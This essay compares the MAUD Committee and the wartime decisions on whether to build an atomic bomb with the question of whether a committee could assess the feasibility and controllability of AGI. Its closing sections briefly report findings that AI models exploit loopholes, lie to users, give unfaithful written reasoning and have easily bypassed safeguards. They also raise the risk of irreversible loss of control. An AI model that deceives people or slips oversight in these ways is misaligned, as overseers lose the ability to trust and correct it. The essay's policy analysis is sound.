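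The secret was hard to keep, partly because the secrecy itself was a clue. When well-known American physicists stopped publishing on fission, Soviet scientists inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

### Countries where a finding did not lead to a bomb

The Soviet government also had the MAUD Committee's conclusions. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy, was private secretary to Lord Hankey, whose committee was reviewing the report for the British government. He passed on a summary in September 1941, so Moscow had it at about the same time as most American scientists, and perhaps slightly before them. The summary had very little effect at first. Germany had invaded in June, and the Soviet government had cut the priority of its nuclear research. The programme began to grow after the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, reported to Stalin on the British papers in March 1942, but in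 1943 it still had only about 20 scientists, 30 support staff and a couple of tonnes of uranium. The great expansion came immediately after Hiroshima, which removed any doubt that a bomb was possible. Stalin's government might have moved faster on the same evidence in peacetime, so the Soviet case mostly shows how much a finding's effect depends on whether a country is free to act on it.

Germany had the resources for a bomb programme. Ord points out that it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. Its physicists had worked out by July 1940 that plutonium might make a bomb, and in April 1942 they got more neutrons out of an experimental reactor than they put in, three months before the Americans. Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, realised after the war that this had been the moment to ask for a much larger programme, but the physicists did not ask. Albert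 Speer, the armaments minister, discussed fission with Heisenberg and others and left Hitler with the impression that there was not much to gain from it. Goldberg attributes the decision to the Germans' confidence. They expected a short war, did not think a bomb could be ready in time, and assumed that if they could not build one, nobody could.

Japan had the closest equivalent to a MAUD Committee that reached a negative conclusion. From July 1942 to March 1943 a navy committee under the physicist Yoshio Nishina studied whether a bomb was practicable. Its members agreed with the British that a bomb was possible in principle, but concluded that even the United States would have difficulty making one during the war. The navy dropped the subject for that reason, though the army went on supporting Nishina's research.

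### What turned a finding into a commitment

The cases suggest six conditions:

| | Britain, 1941 | United States, 1941–42 | Soviet Union, 1941–43 | Germany, 1942 | Japanese navy, 1942–43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible authors | Yes | Yes, after its own review | Known only through spies | Yes | Yes |
| Costed plan for a wartime bomb | Yes | Yes | Britain's | No | No |
| Persistent advocate | Lindemann | Oliphant, Lawrence | Few at first | None | None |
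| Official with access to the leader | Lindemann | Bush | Beria | Speer | None |
| Spare industrial capacity | Too little | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| Fear of a rival's bomb | Strong | Strong | Weaker | Little | Little |
| Result | Programme, no wartime bomb | Bomb in 1945 | Small programme | Reactor research | Navy withdrew |

Five countries are too few to test six conditions, particularly as Germany and Japan lacked several at once. Comparing cases that differ in fewer ways is more informative. In October 1939 Roosevelt had a warning signed by Einstein, a messenger with access to him, and the largest industrial economy in the world, but no costed plan for a bomb. He authorised a committee that started with $6,000. Two years later Bush brought him a costed plan, and Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible. The war had become much more threatening in between, so the plan does not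 fully explain his decision, but it gave him something specific to approve.

The delay in the summer of 1941 shows that advocates mattered. Bush had the British plan in July but made little use of it until October. The United States had the same factories and the same fear of Germany throughout, but by October Conant had stopped resisting and the official report had arrived. Bush's access to Roosevelt then made the rest much easier. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves said that Bush "handled all relations with the White House" until well into 1944.

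Industrial capacity explains most of the difference between Britain and the United States. Churchill decided sooner than the Americans, on the same evidence and with at least as much reason to be afraid, but only the United States could afford a programme that cost 40 times the estimate.

Fear of a German bomb was a large part of the argument for building one. It was present at every stage in both countries, so their histories cannot show what would have happened without it. By 1942 Conant believed that only a Nazi bomb could change the outcome of the war, and according to Hershberg, Roosevelt agreed. American scientists generally assumed that the Germans were at least a year ahead. In fact the German government was deciding against a large bomb programme at about the time Roosevelt was committing himself to one.

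## Whether AGI could be assessed in the same way

Ord calls the history of the bomb "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and warns against treating it as a map. When he wrote, the world was not on the brink of total war and AI was not a weapon. He expected companies, and perhaps open academic projects, to do much of what governments did in the 1940s. He also thinks chance plays such a large part in developing such a technology that the same starting point could lead to a different outcome.

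Ord warns that people can mean opposite things by "conservative", a caution that applies to any committee that has to make an estimate. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and take precautions. Ord says the same confusion arose at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers took a conservative assumption to mean that progress would be no faster than expected, and safety experts took it to mean that progress would be faster. A government that asks for a "conservative" date for AGI should therefore say whether it wants an early or a late one.

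Ord does not propose a MAUD-style committee for AGI. The closest proposal is in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), where Levin and Maas asked how anyone could tell that AGI was one Manhattan Project away. They meant a stage, which they called the runway, when researchers have divided the problem into parts that engineers can work on simultaneously, so that a huge budget would cut the remaining time to a few years. Before the runway, extra money speeds up progress much less. In their example, the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. They suggested six signs of the runway, including a clear list of sub-problems, a known relation between resources and results, and sudden changes in the behaviour of companies and governments. They wanted a research programme, rather than an official committee, to refine these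 signs.

The case for an AGI version of the MAUD Report rests on five premises that need to be tested: people can define the target, some measurable quantity governs success, doubt about feasibility is what holds back commitment, a credible committee can settle that doubt, and whether to go ahead is the government's decision.

### Defining the target

The MAUD Committee never had to explain what would count as a bomb. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina pointed out that everyone on the project knew after the first test that they had succeeded, whereas researchers don't agree on how they would recognise AGI. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, quotes a 1997 definition in its guide *AGI* that covers systems usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter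 defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system that did most paid work better than people but was useless for military operations could meet OpenAI's definition and fail the older one.

American officials have since made the vocabulary more confusing. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that the federal government now says "super intelligence" where it used to say "artificial intelligence". Researchers use the term for AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office to match and said that the office's mission had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). A committee that told this government superintelligence was feasible would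 first have to explain that it was using the researchers' definition, because the government now applies the term to software it already has.

A committee could avoid the problem by assessing something narrower than AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a roundtable of about 80 people from government, industry and research, held in the US Capitol in September 2025. Many of them wanted to replace "AGI" with specific thresholds, such as the ability to automate a large part of research and development or to work alone for long periods. A committee could advise a government on whether AI was likely to pass one of these thresholds. This would not settle whether AGI was possible, but the government might find it more useful.

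### Something to measure

In 1941 the feasibility of the bomb depended heavily on the critical mass, which physicists could calculate from laboratory measurements, although they could not test the bomb itself on a small scale. AI developers can test each model before they build a larger one, but they have no agreed quantity, comparable to the critical mass, for judging whether AGI is feasible.

The closest analogy to a chain reaction is AI that improves AI. One speaker at the roundtable defined AGI as a system that could "automate the process of automation" by greatly speeding up AI research. If each generation of AI led to the next quickly enough, progress could sustain itself. Peierls had a formula for calculating a critical size from measured constants. Scaling laws describe how AI performance improves with more data and computing power, but nobody knows what level of performance would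 make AI research self-sustaining.

A company can measure the relevant ability directly by counting how many research tasks its agents complete unaided, but a success rate is hard to turn into a forecast. Suppose a project needs ten tasks in a row and an agent has an independent 50 per cent chance of completing each one. It would finish the project about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80 per cent, it would finish about once in nine. Real agents can check their work and try again, so they may do far better, but their success rate on single tasks does not show how much better. If employees choose which tasks to hand over, the success rate could also rise because they choose more suitable ones. Even agents that completed every short task might not speed up research much if it was held up by a lack of computing power or good ideas.

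GO-Science, the British government's science office, wrote in 2023 that there were no universally agreed metrics for particularly dangerous or helpful characteristics of AI. Two years later, participants at the Capitol roundtable thought existing benchmarks were still poorly suited to judging strategic risk.

### Whether doubt is holding anyone back

Governments hesitated over the bomb because they might spend a fortune and get nothing. In 2020 Levin and Maas estimated that a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year, which they considered effectively beyond the means of private companies. No AI laboratory then had even multibillion-dollar annual funding, which they took as evidence against a runway. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta now each spend tens of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres for AI, and did not wait for an official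 finding.

Levin and Maas counted a sudden rise in funding as one sign of the runway, so by their test it may have arrived. But companies can make money from data centres by selling today's AI, and they can build them without believing that AGI is near. A government paying for a bomb is in a very different position. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. The backers of these projects can expect some return even if superintelligence never comes.

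A feasibility finding could still influence people who are not building AI. Some sceptics think AGI is too distant or too incoherent an idea to deserve much attention from policymakers. A well-supported finding might persuade a government to plan for emergencies or pay for safety research, but AI companies hardly need one to keep building.

### Who could settle the question

The physicists on the MAUD Committee could measure the quantities they disagreed about. Several of the official bodies that now assess advanced AI have a much broader task. The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what AI can do and what risks it poses. According to the House of Lords Library, the 30 countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned the 2025 edition. *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, an opinion piece in Transformer, cites a warning in the latest edition about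 AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise research every year without prescribing policy.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models itself, so it has more in common with Chadwick's laboratory. In December 2025 it warned that the worst case could be "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". The warning did not include estimates of cost or date like those the MAUD Committee gave.

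A Pentagon committee has the task most similar to MAUD's. The US defence act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, an entry in a database of AI laws, says the committee must meet every quarter. According to ARI, an advocacy group that supported the provision, the committee's duties include analysing how and when AGI might develop, assessing rivals' progress towards it and evaluating military uses. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

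According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and most of its members are senior defence officials. That makes it more like the chiefs of staff who approved the British bomb programme than the physicists who wrote the MAUD Report. It could still produce a useful assessment, but it would probably depend for much of its evidence on companies that know more about their unreleased models than anyone outside. MAUD's members also had an interest in the outcome, but American physicists could check their main numbers independently. Participants in the Capitol roundtable suggested that the government develop its own capacity to test advanced AI, which would make it less dependent on the companies.

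### Arguments about a state programme

Only a government could pay for the bomb, but the American government has so far left companies to build advanced AI. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes a Super Intelligence Force that the White House set up to carry out an accord with six leading developers. Under the plan, the industry may get its own body to set safety and security standards. The Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

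Others have wanted the government to do much more. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". Supporters of such a programme often argue that an authoritarian rival might otherwise get there first, or that government involvement would improve security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A single project would also be easier to stop than several competing ones, if its leaders were willing.

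Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance. They expect this threat to deter such bids, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack, and they argue that cyberattacks or strikes on data centres would be relatively easy. The Allies similarly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, and did so repeatedly, but by then Germany had already decided against a large bomb programme. Sabotage therefore doesn't prove that the target is close to succeeding.

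The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks a state programme would be disastrous even without sabotage. He argues that AI that is better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself faster than anyone could control. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he calls the proposed contest a "suicide race" and criticises the commission for apparently consulting few AI experts. He mainly objects to building uncontrollable AI, and that objection applies to companies as much as to governments.

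A race may also begin by mistake. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. In the late 1950s American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviets had four, when the United States had about forty. The commission's proposal assumes a race with China, but participants in the Capitol roundtable thought that China was working harder on spreading AI through its industries than on AGI. Ord defends the decision to race Germany as reasonable given the evidence at the time, but better evidence about Germany's progress would have been extremely valuable. An AGI committee should probably look for evidence about a rival's progress before discussing a crash programme.

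A positive finding could start a race. Levin and Maas warn that a government that believes it can sprint to AGI will assume its rivals can too, and may therefore start at once. They still prefer open assessment to governments guessing in private. A secret finding might not stay secret for long, since the Soviet government got a summary of the MAUD Report within weeks of Churchill's decision.

### Assessing control instead

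In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. A committee could look for that consensus by asking whether anyone knows how to control superintelligence, instead of whether anyone can build it. Many more people doubt that superintelligence can be controlled than doubt that companies will keep trying to build it. In a 2026 survey, dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans will lose control of AI at 10 per cent or more (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*). But such odds, like Tizard's 100,000 to 1, are hard to check.

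The Manhattan Project had to make a similar assessment. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. Further calculations convinced Teller and the others that this was impossible. Ord is glad that they checked but unhappy that secrecy ruled out outside review and that the people checking wanted their country to have the bomb.

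Ord worries because of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The scientists at Los Alamos wrongly assumed that one of the lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted. Since they made this error after longer study, Ord doubts that the chance of a major error in 1942 was below 1 per cent. He suggests that the project should have had a red team to make the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate group to repeat the analysis independently. An AI committee could easily do both.

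Finding something to calculate would be harder for AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government AGI project should continually assess how hard it is to make AI do what its developers intend. Trouble stopping models from deceiving people or exploiting loopholes in their instructions would suggest that this was hard, while methods that kept working as models grew would suggest that it was not. The project would test its models each time it increased their computing power by a set amount, and a board with legal authority could refuse permission to continue.

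Some of the evidence from current models is discouraging. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out that models exploit loopholes and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts, and that people can fairly easily get round the models' safeguards. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning does not always reflect how they reached the answer. These results would make it hard for a committee today to report that developers know how to control superintelligence, though they do not show that it is uncontrollable.

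A method that controls today's models might fail on one much more capable than its overseers, and the only complete test would be to build such a model. If the MAUD Committee had been wrong about its untested bomb, Britain would have wasted the money it spent on a plant, whereas losing control of a superintelligence could be irreversible.

People who want to slow development disagree about what should end the delay. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs and restrict research until development was safe, possibly for decades. They accept that this would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and America's lead. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Agreeing on a date is easier than reaching a scientific consensus, but the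 problem of control may not be solved by then.

A committee assessing AGI might well report that it does not know the answer. In 1941 such a report would probably have meant no British bomb programme, because the government was waiting for a reason to start. AI companies are already trying to build AGI, so an uncertain report would change little unless governments had agreed beforehand to treat uncertainty as a reason to stop. Szilard would have called that rule conservative, although Fermi might have thought it conservative to continue.
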